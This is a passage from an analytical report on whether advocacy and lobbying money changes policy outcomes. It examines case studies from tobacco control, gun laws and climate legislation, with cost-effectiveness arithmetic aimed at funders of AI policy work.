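
California voters had also sided with an outspent campaign in 1988, when they passed Proposition 99. It raised the cigarette tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack and reserved part of the revenue for anti-smoking education. The tobacco industry spent about $21 million against it, roughly ten times what supporters spent. If a side's chance of winning equalled its share of the spending, the measure would have had about a 9% chance, but it won 58% of the vote. One result cannot refute that model, but this one fits the view that public opinion mattered more than either side's money. The win also brought in more money for tobacco control. In 1991 California spent $6.43 per person on it, while every other state spent less than 50 cents.

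The industry had more success in Congress. In 1998 a Senate committee voted 19 to 1 for a bill by Senator John McCain that would have raised the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack and cost the companies about $516 billion over 25 years. The companies spent about $40 million on advertising that attacked the bill as a tax increase. In June its supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the bill died.

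The advertising may have killed the bill, since it only had to sway three senators. But Republican leaders also opposed the bill, and no one can observe how the Senate would have voted without the advertisements. The size of the campaign is not evidence that it worked, because $40 million would have been worth spending to cut the bill's chances by 0.1 percentage points, even if the companies had expected to bear only a tenth of the bill's cost and pass the rest on to smokers.

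Private donors also funded tobacco-control campaigns. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, spent roughly $700 million on tobacco control over about two decades, including grants to state coalitions through a programme called SmokeLess States. Since 2006 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, has committed more than $1.5 billion to tobacco control, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Neither programme offers as good a comparison as ASSIST. SmokeLess States gave money in many of the states that ASSIST funded and many that it did not. Bloomberg's programme began a year after the start of a global tobacco treaty that committed most governments to similar policies.

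### The slowdown after 2009

If advocacy has diminishing returns, progress should slow once campaigners have won the easier places. *Stuck in Neutral* (Holmes, King and Babb, 2016) found such a slowdown in state tobacco policy. In 2000, no state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. By the end of 2009, 21 states and Washington, DC did. Four more states followed in 2010, but only one, North Dakota, in the next four years. The average state cigarette tax rose by 92 cents between 2000 and 2009, but by only 20 cents over the next five years.

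The smaller number of states left to adopt a ban explains only a little of the slowdown. From 2005 to 2010, about 10% of the places without a full ban adopted one each year. At that rate, eight or nine of the 25 remaining places would have adopted one from 2011 to 2014, but only one did.

The better explanation may be that the states where a ban was easiest to pass had already passed one. By 2014, 83% of Midwestern states had a full ban but only 18% of Southern ones, where tobacco growing is concentrated and taxes are lowest. No Southern state had adopted one since 2008. But the same slowdown appears outside the South, where about 14% of the states without a ban adopted one each year from 2005 to 2010. At that pace, about five more would have done so in the next four years, but only one did. Passing a ban may have been difficult in some of the remaining states for other reasons. Several had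 already passed partial restrictions, and Holmes and colleagues cite research that states are slow to strengthen such laws.

These explanations are forms of diminishing returns, so a funder who joins late should expect less for each dollar. A rival explanation is that campaigners had less money. Holmes and colleagues mention recent cuts in state funding for tobacco control, along with industry opposition and uncertainty over how to treat e-cigarettes. If spending fell as fast as progress did, the return on each dollar may not have changed. Tobacco taxes also depended on factors other than advocacy. Twenty-one states raised them in 2002 and 14 in 2009, both years when recessions had caused state budget shortfalls.

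At least 697 cities, counties and other localities had full bans, and the number kept rising while state progress stalled, so the return on local campaigns may have held up better. But eight of the states without a full ban also prevented local governments from passing stricter rules in at least some settings, which limited local campaigns where they were most needed.

The slowdown is moderate evidence that returns to state campaigns fell. It doesn't show by how much, because no one has matched the number of new laws to what campaigners spent in each period.

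### What made tobacco unusual

Tobacco campaigners had advantages that most causes lack. The science was settled long before ASSIST began. The US surgeon general had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1986 the surgeon general and the National Academy of Sciences each reported that smoke harms non-smokers, which gave legislators a reason to restrict smoking even if they thought smokers should be free to risk their own health. The harm was also easy to see and count, and by 2003 the CDC attributed more than 440,000 American deaths a year to cigarettes. By contrast, experts still disagree about how likely the most serious harms from AI are, and some of those harms have not happened.

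Lawsuits achieved results that advocacy funding could not have bought. In the 1990s, state attorneys general sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The cases forced the release of internal documents that damaged the industry's reputation, and in November 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. Advocates in both funded and unfunded states benefited, so the ASSIST comparison between them does not capture this part of the campaign's success.

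ASSIST's coalitions also built on existing groundwork. NCI's partner in the programme, the American Cancer Society, had volunteers across the country and had warned the public about smoking for decades. A new AI policy group has to pay for much of that groundwork itself, and ASSIST's cost per point does not include it. Even with these advantages, no state had a full ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars until Delaware's took effect in 2002, 38 years after the surgeon general's first report.

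## Guns: parity in spending without parity in results

Until 2012, campaigners for stricter gun laws had little of the government money or national volunteer network that tobacco campaigners had. By 2018 they were outspending the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, in a national election. Their record shows what happened when a heavily outspent side caught up in at least one kind of spending.

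### The movement before 2012

Most Americans have long told pollsters that they want stricter gun laws, but few joined groups that campaigned for them. The political scientist Kristin Goss, in *Disarmed*, attributes this to a lack of patrons, a message that did not move people to act, and campaigners' choice of strategy. Many sought national restrictions before winning smaller ones in cities and states, the reverse of what California's anti-smoking campaigners did. In a 2012 brief, Goss added that the NRA and its allies attracted millions of paying members with magazines, sports facilities and social events, while gun-control groups had a few committed leaders and tens of thousands of followers.

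After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, Michael Bloomberg supplied some of what the gun control movement had been missing. He was already funding a coalition of mayors against illegal guns, and in 2014 he merged it with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer network that a mother in Indiana had started the day after the shooting. He pledged $50 million that year to the combined group, Everytown for Gun Safety. In 2018 he was still providing about a third of its budget, according to Hakim and Shorey, in *Gun Control Groups Eclipse NRA in Election Spending*.

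### Who outspent whom

The side that spent less on elections in 2014 outspent the other in 2024. The figures below come from The Washington Times (2016) for 2014, Hakim and Shorey for 2018, Fortune (2022) and Government Executive for 2020, and OpenSecrets' *Follow the money behind the gun control debate* (2025) and Smoking Gun's *NSSF Fails to Fill the Void Left by NRA* for 2024. They are not strictly comparable, because the 2018 row includes state races and the last two rows count only what groups spent independently of federal candidates.

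| Election | Gun-control groups | NRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $13.8M | $31M |
| 2018 | at least $37M | at least $20M |
| 2020 | $16.6M | $29.3M |
| 2024 | $18.3M | about $10M |

In 2016 the NRA spent $54.4 million, while OpenSecrets lists only $14,000 in spending by gun-control groups. The $14,000 excludes state ballot measures, on which supporters of background checks spent about $28 million that year in Nevada and Maine alone.

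Gun-control groups never came close to matching gun-rights groups' spending on lobbying. They spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying in 2013 and $2.9 million in 2021, while gun-rights groups spent $15.2 million and about $15.8 million, according to Axios' *Gun rights supporters outspent gun control advocates 5 to 1 last year* (2022). The NRA also still takes in more money overall. It took in $387 million in 2022 and 2023, compared with $218 million for Everytown's charity and its 501(c)(4), by Capital Research Center's figures.

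But the NRA has shrunk quickly. Its revenue fell from $353 million in 2018 to $174 million in 2024, and it spent more than $255 million on legal fees over those years, according to Paddock Post's *How the NRA Spends Revenue* (2026). New York's attorney general had sued it over misuse of funds. Smoking Gun's *NRA Tax Filings Reveal Sixth Straight Year of Declining Revenue* reports that the NRA's political arm spent $11.2 million in 2024, 15% of what it spent in 2016. Other gun-rights groups did not make up the difference in election spending.

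The NRA's decline comes close to a natural experiment, because it had more to do with the group's finances than with any change in gun politics. If the NRA's money had been the main obstacle to stricter laws, those laws should have become easier to pass as the money shrank.

### Two votes in Congress

In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate voted on a proposal by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported such checks. The proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

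Congress did pass a gun law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Raw Story calls it the most significant federal gun safety legislation in decades. It required closer background checks on buyers under 21 and funded mental health care and violence prevention, but it did not extend background checks to private sales in general. The Senate passed it 65 to 33, and 29 Republicans across the two chambers voted for it.

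Every Senate Democrat supported the 2022 law, whereas four had opposed the 2013 proposal on its merits. That is weak evidence that Everytown had changed Democrats' minds, because Republicans had since won all four of those seats. The law needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate, and several things may explain why it got them this time. The bill was more modest. The NRA had less money, and cut its federal lobbying from $4.9 million in 2021 to $2.6 million in 2022. The Uvalde shooting came ten days after a mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. These causes can't be separated using one law, but gun-control groups won it while gun-rights groups were still spending about five times as much on lobbying.

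### Nevada and Maine

Bloomberg's early spending went mainly to state elections and ballot measures, which the Senate could not block. In November 2016 Nevada and Maine voted on similar proposals to require background checks for most private gun sales. Everytown was the main funder of both campaigns. Hillary Clinton carried each state by between two and three percentage points on the same day, so the two electorates were politically similar.

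| | Nevada, Question 1 | Maine, Question 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent in favour | about $20M | about $8M |
| Spent against | about $6.6M | about $1.3M |
| Yes vote | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Margin | won by about 9,900 votes | lost by about 27,400 votes |

Supporters outspent opponents six to one in Maine, where they lost, and three to one in Nevada, where they won. Tullock's formula would have given Maine's measure an 86% chance of passing and Nevada's 75%. Maine's electorate is more rural, and Nevada's measure won a majority only in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas.

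The money may still have decided the result in Nevada. Changing about 4,950 votes from yes to no would have reversed it, so the campaign made the difference if it won over one voter for every $4,000 it spent. Maine's supporters needed to win over another 13,700 voters. If each voter cost $500 to persuade, Maine's campaign would have needed about $6.9 million more to win, and Nevada's could have spent at most $2.5 million less and still won. An extra $1 million for either campaign would then not have changed the result, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

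The measure that won in Nevada then went unenforced. It required gun dealers to run the new checks through the FBI instead of the state's own system. In December 2016 the FBI declined to carry them out, and the state's attorney general, Adam Laxalt, a Republican who had opposed the measure, concluded that Nevadans could not be made to comply. Nevada's constitution stops legislators from amending a voter-approved law for three years. The state passed a workable replacement only after a Democrat won the governorship in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. Supporters had spent $20 million on a law that nobody enforced for three years, though legislators could cite the popular vote when they repaired it.

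Maine later tightened its gun laws as well. In October 2023 a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston. The next spring the Democratic legislature extended background checks to gun shows and advertised sales, and in November 2025 about 63% of voters approved a "red flag" law, which lets courts temporarily take guns from people they judge dangerous.

### Laws in both directions

State gun laws diverged over the same years. Between 2012 and the end of 2025, the number of states with red flag laws rose from two to 22, and the number that let adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit rose from four to 29. Thirteen of those 29 states dropped the permit requirement between 2021 and 2024, while the NRA was cutting its state lobbying. Raw Story found that this spending fell nearly 65% in the 19 states with usable records, from $1.3 million in 2020 to $458,000 in 2023. The NRA's earlier spending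 may have had delayed effects, but the loosening of carry laws did not depend on its current budget.

Party control predicts these changes far better than spending does. In Virginia, a Republican governor vetoed bans on the sale of assault weapons in 2024 and 2025. Democrat Abigail Spanberger took office in January 2026, and the state enacted restrictions on assault weapons and large magazines that year, according to Legis1.

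### When a shock helps the other side

Advocates often hope that a crisis will change policy when money can't. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) tested this using state gun legislation from 1989 to 2014, which included more than 20,000 bills and about 3,200 enacted laws. The place and year of a mass shooting are close to random, so shootings provide a natural experiment. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) also found that mass shootings were largely random after accounting for population.

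A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the following year by 15%, and by more when it drew more press coverage. Per death, it had about 80 times the effect of an ordinary gun homicide. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting doubled the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, even under Democratic control, but states passed only about two and a half gun laws a year on average, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

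Republican legislators were not simply following local voters. Yousaf found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where a mass shooting took place. *Mobilize for Our Lives?* (Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin 2020) found little or no electoral effect from school shootings, so even that small loss is disputed. Legislators who believed that more armed citizens would stop the next gunman had their own reason to act after a shooting, and gun-rights groups had bills ready.

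The data end in 2014, the year Bloomberg founded Everytown, so they describe a period when one side was much better prepared. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that with stronger organising, well-informed advocates of stricter laws should be ready with specific policies whenever guns are in the news. Some later cases fit this. Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and passed a red flag law within a month of the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland. The federal law of 2022 and Maine's law of 2024 also followed shootings. But these are well-known successes, and nobody has compared their number with the number of shootings after which states did nothing or loosened their laws.

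For a funder, the yearly value of preparing for a crisis is the chance that one occurs, times the chance that it happens where the legislature is friendly, times the amount by which preparation raises a bill's chance of passing. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year on staff and draft bills, a crisis comes one year in five, and half of all crises happen where the legislature is friendly. If preparation raises a bill's chance of passing there by 10 percentage points, each $1 million adds an average of one point. If preparation has no effect, which the results up to 2014 cannot rule out, the return is zero. If the staff could also reduce the chance of a loosening law by 10 points in the unfriendly half, the return would double to two points, so a crisis fund also needs a plan for defence.

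The same holds for a serious AI accident. It could help advocates of mandatory testing, but companies could also present it as a reason for federal preemption. A funder who expects only the first outcome will overestimate the return on waiting.

### Why the rights side kept its advantage

One explanation is that opponents of gun control care more about the issue when they vote. After Colorado expanded background checks and limited magazine size in 2013, voters recalled two Democratic state senators who had supported the laws, although the senators' defenders outspent the recall campaigns by roughly five to one. The ballot results also fit this explanation. Nationally, 81% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2021 that they supported checks on private sales, according to OpenSecrets, but only about half of voters in Nevada and Maine voted for them. Everytown seems to doubt that the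 gun issue alone will win swing seats. Solender (2026) reports in *Gun safety groups jump into midterms with $10 million assist for Democrats* that Everytown's joint advertising campaign with House Democrats' main super PAC covered public safety broadly, including border security and hiring more police.

This intensity does not seem to depend on the NRA as an organisation. Its income from membership dues in 2024 was 30% of what it was in 2018. *The Gun Lobby's Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026), by the gun-control group Giffords, argues that the gun lobby can no longer make or break Republicans in primaries. If so, Republican lawmakers now oppose gun control without much pressure from the lobby, perhaps because their voters and party oppose it, and outspending the lobby will not change their position.

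The Senate's rules account for the 2013 defeat more directly. Each state has two senators whatever its population, which favours rural states, and the proposal's 54 votes would have been enough under simple majority rule. The Republican House might still have rejected it. But the Senate played no role in Maine's vote or the spread of permitless carry, so its design explains only the federal results.

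Federal gun policy has since become less restrictive. Congress removed the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles from January 2026. *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Gun Safety* (Kozub 2026), published on Everytown's voter site, counts more than 30 changes the federal firearms agency made in April 2026 that made guns easier to get or harder to trace. The Brady Campaign's *Gun Violence Prevention Majorities Win Control of House and Senate* (2026) reports that both chambers changed hands in November. A new gun law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, whose administration made the April changes.

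Court rulings can undo state gun laws that advocates spent money to pass. The Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own guns in 2008, and in 2022 it struck down New York's strict limits on carrying them, two days before the federal law took effect. Gun-rights groups other than the NRA have put much of their money into lawsuits, according to the journalist Stephen Gutowski in Central Florida Public Media's *How the gun lobby has influenced the 2024 election* (2024). On December 2, 2026, the court heard challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois. The justices appeared divided, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court appears divided over AR-15 bans* (2026), and the outcome probably depends on Amy Coney Barrett and John Roberts. About a dozen states have such bans, and a broad ruling against them could void them all.

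## Climate: a lost bill, a won bill and its partial repeal

American climate campaigners lost their biggest bill in 2010, won a different one in 2022 and saw Congress repeal much of it in 2025. The 2010 defeat is unusually useful to a funder because people bet on the bill while Congress debated it, and two economists used the odds to estimate how much lobbying had changed its chances of passing.

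The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey, would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The cap would have cut covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In July 2010 Senate leaders dropped their version without a vote because they were far short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

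### Measuring lobbying with a betting market

Lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, and its public statements may mislead. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) instead used market prices to infer companies' positions.

The economists estimated the law's chances using Intrade, an online betting exchange, which offered a contract that paid out only if a national cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If the contract sold for 40% of its payout, traders on average gave the law about a 40% chance. The economists then checked how each company's shares moved when the odds changed. Suppose the odds rise by 10 percentage points in two days, and a company's shares rise 0.3% more than the wider market would explain. Passing the law would then be worth about 3% of the company's value, so the company is an expected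 winner. If its shares do worse than the wider market would explain, it is an expected loser.

Next they matched each company with its spending in the lobbying reports. Companies with more to gain or lose spent more. According to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, the top spenders among expected winners were General Electric ($53.7 million) and the Californian utility PG&E ($49.7 million). The top spenders among expected losers were FedEx ($35.8 million) and Boeing ($27.7 million).

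The last step was a contest model. Like Kang's model of energy lobbying, it assumes that a company stops spending when its last dollar brings back only a dollar in expected gain. Under this assumption, the effect of each dollar can be inferred from the company's stakes and spending.

Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary by EPIC, Rode's institute at the University of Chicago. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, roughly 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

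The study's best-known figure, an expected social cost of $60 billion, is 13% of $467 billion, an estimate of the worldwide damage from the emissions the bill would have prevented (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). The $467 billion estimate leaves out the cost of carrying out the bill. It also depends on what would have happened without the bill, and American emissions fell substantially in the following decade without a national cap, mainly because power companies switched from coal to gas. A funder who accepted the full $467 billion would break even on $1 million if it raised the bill's chances by 0.0002 percentage points, an effect far too small for any study to detect.

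### Diminishing returns and the opponents' advantage

The study found diminishing returns on both sides, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary by Meng's research group, emLab. An earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (Meng 2014), gives a sense of how fast returns fell. It found that a company that lobbied twice as much as another typically had only about 28% more at stake if it stood to gain, and 37% more if it stood to lose. If every company lobbied until its last dollar broke even, the bigger spender's last dollar moved the odds by about a quarter less than the smaller spender's. Doubling a company's spending would then raise its total effect by about half, compared with only 22% in Kang's study.

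The study also found that expected losers achieved more per dollar than expected winners. The winners spent more in total, yet lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chances. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that opponents may have been better at organising, gathering information about the bill's effects or lobbying on related issues, but said they lacked the data to tell which. The result fits evidence from other lobbying studies that blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

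The study also suggests that a bill's design affects its chances. Waxman–Markey gave free permits to some industries that used a lot of energy. Meng's earlier paper used market data to estimate that, if the bill had become law, the change in value of companies just above the threshold for free permits would have been about 6 percentage points more favourable than that of companies just below it. Meng and Rode calculated that aiming more of the free permits at likely opponents would have made the bill more likely to pass. A policy researcher who finds such a change might therefore help a bill more than another lobbyist would, although the concession gives away some public money.

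### What the estimate assumes

The betting market was small. Meng's earlier paper reports that 143 people traded $190,000 worth of contracts over 20 months, and one of them bought 38% of all the contracts sold. Meng repeated the analysis without the days when the two largest traders were active and got similar results, so manipulation probably didn't produce them. The odds averaged 24% over the life of the contract, well below the 42% in the later study. If 24% is the better figure, the same lobbying may have lowered the bill's chances by a different number of percentage points.

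The amount spent is also uncertain, because companies don't have to divide their lobbying totals among issues. Meng's earlier paper counted $1.5 billion in spending from lobbying reports that mentioned the bill or related ones, about twice the figure in the later study. Some of that money almost certainly went to lobbying on other issues. FedEx, for example, was lobbying in the same years against a change in labour law that its rival UPS supported.

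The model also assumes that expected losers lobbied against the bill and expected winners lobbied for it. Duke Energy may not fit this assumption. It belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of companies and environmental groups that lobbied for cap and trade, yet investors expected it to lose from the bill. Duke may have been lobbying for more free permits. That would have changed the bill's content and perhaps made it easier to pass, but the model would count Duke's spending as opposition.

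The opponents' advantage is less secure than the overall effect. In Meng's earlier paper, the returns to winners and losers did not differ significantly, and the two-to-one advantage for opponents in Kang's study disappeared under another formula. The estimate of the overall effect is steadier, since an earlier version by Rode and Meng put it at up to 12 points. But all versions rely on the assumption that companies know how much their lobbying achieves, and they cover only companies with listed shares, which accounted for about 86% of the spending.

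### Did supporters spend as much as opponents?

Meng and Rode's winners outspent the losers, but other researchers describe supporters of climate policy as heavily outspent. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) cites the sociologist Robert Brulle's finding that opponents of climate policy outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies about ten to one between 2000 and 2016. In *Climate Shift* (2011), Nisbet argued that environmental groups had nearly closed the gap by 2009. The table shows how much the comparison depends on whose spending is counted.

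| Spending in 2009 | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbet: groups' spending on climate and energy | $394M | $259M |
| Nisbet: lobbying on all issues, with allied companies | $229M | $272M |
| Brulle's correction: the same, without companies allied with the bill's supporters | $12.8M | $272M |
| Center for Responsive Politics: environmental groups against the oil and gas industry | $22.4M | $175M |

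The last two rows come from climate blogger Joseph Romm's reply to Nisbet in Grist (2011). Brulle, one of Nisbet's reviewers, withdrew from the project over the spending figures. Romm objected that about 95% of the $229 million was the entire lobbying budget of companies such as General Electric and BP, which lobbied on dozens of subjects. Nisbet had acknowledged this and called the totals a measure of each side's capacity, not of what it spent on the bill.

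Meng and Rode's results strengthen Romm's objection. Nisbet counted Duke Energy, Walmart and American Electric Power as supporters, but stock prices implied that all three would lose from the bill. The results also count against treating industry as a single bloc, because General Electric and PG&E stood to gain and spent heavily. A company's public support for a bill is therefore weak evidence of whether its lobbying money went toward passing or defeating it. The same caution applies to AI companies that endorse a safety bill while paying dues to a trade group that opposes it.

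The first row is also weak, because Nisbet assumed that large conservation groups spent 10% of their budgets on climate and energy. For WWF, that would have been about all the money it had for public education. By Nisbet's figures, only 19% of the environmental groups' total, or about $75 million, was free of the legal limits on charities' lobbying, compared with about two thirds of their opponents' total, or $173 million.

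According to Nisbet's report, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced a three-year, $300 million campaign in 2008 but spent only $34 million on advertising in 2009. A coal industry coalition pointed to the expected $100 million a year to raise more from its own members, and spent $31 million on advertising. Opponents seem to have mobilised in proportion to the announced budget rather than the Alliance's actual spending.

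Pielke (2011), who had reviewed Nisbet's report, responded that who spent more mattered less than how much environmentalists had spent on a strategy that was bound to fail. David Roberts, replying to Nisbet in Grist, argued that one year's spending is a poor measure of power, because fossil fuel companies had relationships with politicians going back generations and needed only to keep things as they were.

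### Insider bargaining or a popular base

In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) attributes the climate bill's failure to how its supporters spent their money. She compares the climate campaign with the one for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed in March 2010. Climate funders invested in USCAP, where environmental groups and companies negotiated the details of a bill, and in advertising with a general message about jobs and clean energy. Health funders invested in Health Care for America Now (HCAN), which linked unions and community groups across the country and kept pressing Democrats in their districts.

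HCAN raised $47 million, starting early in 2008. Clean Energy Works, the climate movement's nearest equivalent, spent about $50 million on advertising and sent some 200 organisers to 28 states, but it began only after the House had passed the bill. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

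Skocpol also argues that USCAP's bargaining favoured the companies. A company could negotiate inside the coalition while its trade association fought the bill outside. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept conceding on free permits. Meng and Rode would count some of those concessions as sensible, because they reduce opposition. The disagreement is over whether the votes that concessions win are worth the enthusiasm they lose, and in this case the concessions won no Republican senators.

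Eric Pooley, a journalist, wrote a history of the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a USCAP member. The Columbia Journalism Review reported his reply that campaigners had always known USCAP wasn't enough, and had tried to build wider alliances but fallen short. Romm, again in Grist, put 60% of the blame on opponents. Roberts agreed with Skocpol that the Republican Party's move to the right had doomed the partnership with business, but doubted the lessons she drew from health reform.

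That doubt is reasonable. Health reform needed only Democratic votes, and HCAN pressed Democrats. A cap on carbon split the Democrats themselves, because many represented states that depended on coal or oil. Health reform had also been a Democratic priority for decades. HCAN did not win its main demand, a public insurance plan, and Senate insiders told Skocpol that the campaign had made little difference. With only two campaigns to compare, nobody can separate the effect of organising from these other causes. The lesson about timing is stronger, and a dollar for local organising probably does more a year before a bill appears than in the months before the deciding vote.

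### How foundations planned their giving

Much of the climate money followed *Design to Win*, a 2007 report by consultants whom several large foundations had hired in 2006 to work out where philanthropy could prevent the most emissions. The report drew on more than 150 experts, and its top priorities included carbon caps in the United States and Europe. It estimated that philanthropists were giving about $200 million a year to its priorities and called for $600 million more. Foundations then committed over $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new organization set up to distribute the money.

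Nisbet examined 1,248 grants, worth $368 million, that nine foundations following the plan made between 2008 and 2010. About $39 million supported cap and trade, $32 million went towards international agreements and other countries' policies, and $18.7 million opposed coal-fired power plants. Twenty-five organisations received nearly half of the total. By Nisbet's account, the plan barely addressed politics. It ranked policies by the emissions they would prevent if governments adopted them, but a policy's expected return also depends on its chance of adoption. A policy with a 5% chance of preventing 1,000 units of emissions is worth less than one with a 60% chance of preventing 100.

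In 2018 Founders Pledge, a London charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that works on neglected technologies and pollution rules. Founders Pledge has estimated that preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions through the group costs about a dollar or less. The Founders Pledge model uses four inputs from past campaigns: the emissions a policy prevented, how much sooner or more likely the campaign made the policy, the group's share of the credit, and what the group spent.

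Suppose a rule prevents 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, a campaign brings it forward by a year, and the group behind the campaign spent $20 million and deserves a quarter of the credit. The cost is then $0.80 a tonne. If the campaign brought the rule forward by only three months and the group deserves a tenth of the credit, the cost is $8 a tonne. Engineers can estimate the tonnage fairly well, and the spending is in the group's accounts. How far the campaign brought the rule forward and how much credit the group deserves are judgements, and in this example they alone change the answer tenfold. Founders Pledge's later work gave more weight to how far American subsidies make clean technology cheaper in other countries, an effect that is at least as hard to check.

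Two other features bias such estimates in the groups' favor. Analysts choose groups to evaluate partly because of their successes, some of which were luck. The estimate also averages over past spending, whereas donors who follow a recommendation supply later dollars. But the donation would be competitive with some direct ways of cutting emissions even at $100 a tonne, 100 times the estimated cost, so the case for the grant doesn't require a precise estimate.

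### The Inflation Reduction Act and its repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, avoided most of Waxman–Markey's difficulties. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, factories and carbon capture instead of capping emissions, so it created many winners and few obvious losers. Congress first estimated that its energy and climate measures would cost about $370 billion over ten years. Several research groups expected American emissions to fall to about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030 with the law, compared with about 30% without it.

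Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate split 50 to 50, and the vice-president broke the tie. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. Supporters hoped the new factories it subsidized would win over Republicans, since most of the investment went to Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the act's energy credits.

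Those of the 18 who were still in the House the next summer voted for a law that ended many of the credits. Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers, and they too used reconciliation and a vice-president's tie-breaking vote. The law of July 2025 ended the credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms keep theirs only if they begin construction within a year of the law's enactment or start operating by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture largely survived. Congress also postponed a fee on methane leaks until 2034.

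Skocpol argued in 2013 that an enacted law is hard to undo, however imperfect. The health law fits that view, since it survived a repeal attempt in 2017 by one senator's vote. The climate law fits it only in part, because some provisions survived and others did not. The Clean Air Task Force had worked on both carbon capture and methane. The carbon capture credit survived, but the methane fee did not take effect. An estimate made in 2022 that gave every provision the same expected life would have been wrong about both provisions.

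### How the chance of repeal changes the return

Suppose a law would bring $1 billion of benefits a year for ten years, and a $1 million grant raises its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. If repeal were impossible, the grant's expected benefit would be $10 million. If there is a chance r of repeal at the end of each year, the number of years the law can be expected to last is

(1 − (1 − r)^10) / r

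| Yearly chance of repeal | Expected years in force | Expected benefit of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $10M |
| 5% | 8.0 | $8.0M |
| 10% | 6.5 | $6.5M |
| 20% | 4.5 | $4.5M |

A ten-year law that runs in full for three years and then loses half its effect through partial repeal also delivers 6.5 years' worth of benefits. Even a high risk of repeal therefore roughly halves the return on a ten-year law. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much the grant changes the odds of passage, which can be a hundredfold.

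Repeal matters far more when a law's benefits come late. Waxman–Markey's cap was to start in 2012 and tighten until 2050. If the chance of repeal were 5% each year, the law would have had a 14% chance of lasting those 38 years. If it were 2%, the law would have had a 46% chance. An estimate of its benefits that assumes it would have stayed in force is much too high. Repeal threatens the Inflation Reduction Act's benefits less, because a solar farm keeps running after the tax credit that helped pay for it has ended.

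The same arithmetic can be used to value defending a law. After three years, the law in the example has $7 billion of benefits left. If spending $1 million lowers the chance of immediate repeal by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth up to $7 million, about as much as helping to pass a similar law that faces a 10% yearly risk of repeal. Defence should be more cost-effective if blocking a bill is easier than passing one, as the lobbying studies suggest. The 2025 repeal is a reason not to rely on this, since companies that had built factories with the credits lobbied to keep them, and many of the credits were cut anyway. Both the 2022 law and its partial repeal would have failed with one fewer supporter in the Senate.

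## What spending on elections buys

Congress repealed much of the 2022 climate law three years after passing it, mainly because elections had changed its membership. Some donors therefore try to influence who gets elected instead of lobbying current lawmakers. The return depends on how much the money changes a candidate's chance of winning and how differently the rival candidates would act in office. Researchers have often measured how campaign spending affects votes, but much less often how it affects policy.

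### Advertising and campaign contact

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of presidential campaign advertising between 2004 and 2012 because of federal broadcasting rules. When one side's lead in advertising grew by one standard deviation, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point, Spenkuch and Toniatti found. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied more than 2,250 elections from 2000 to 2016. They estimated that every 1,000 advertisements a campaign runs beyond its opponent's total add 0.2 points to its share of the vote, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*

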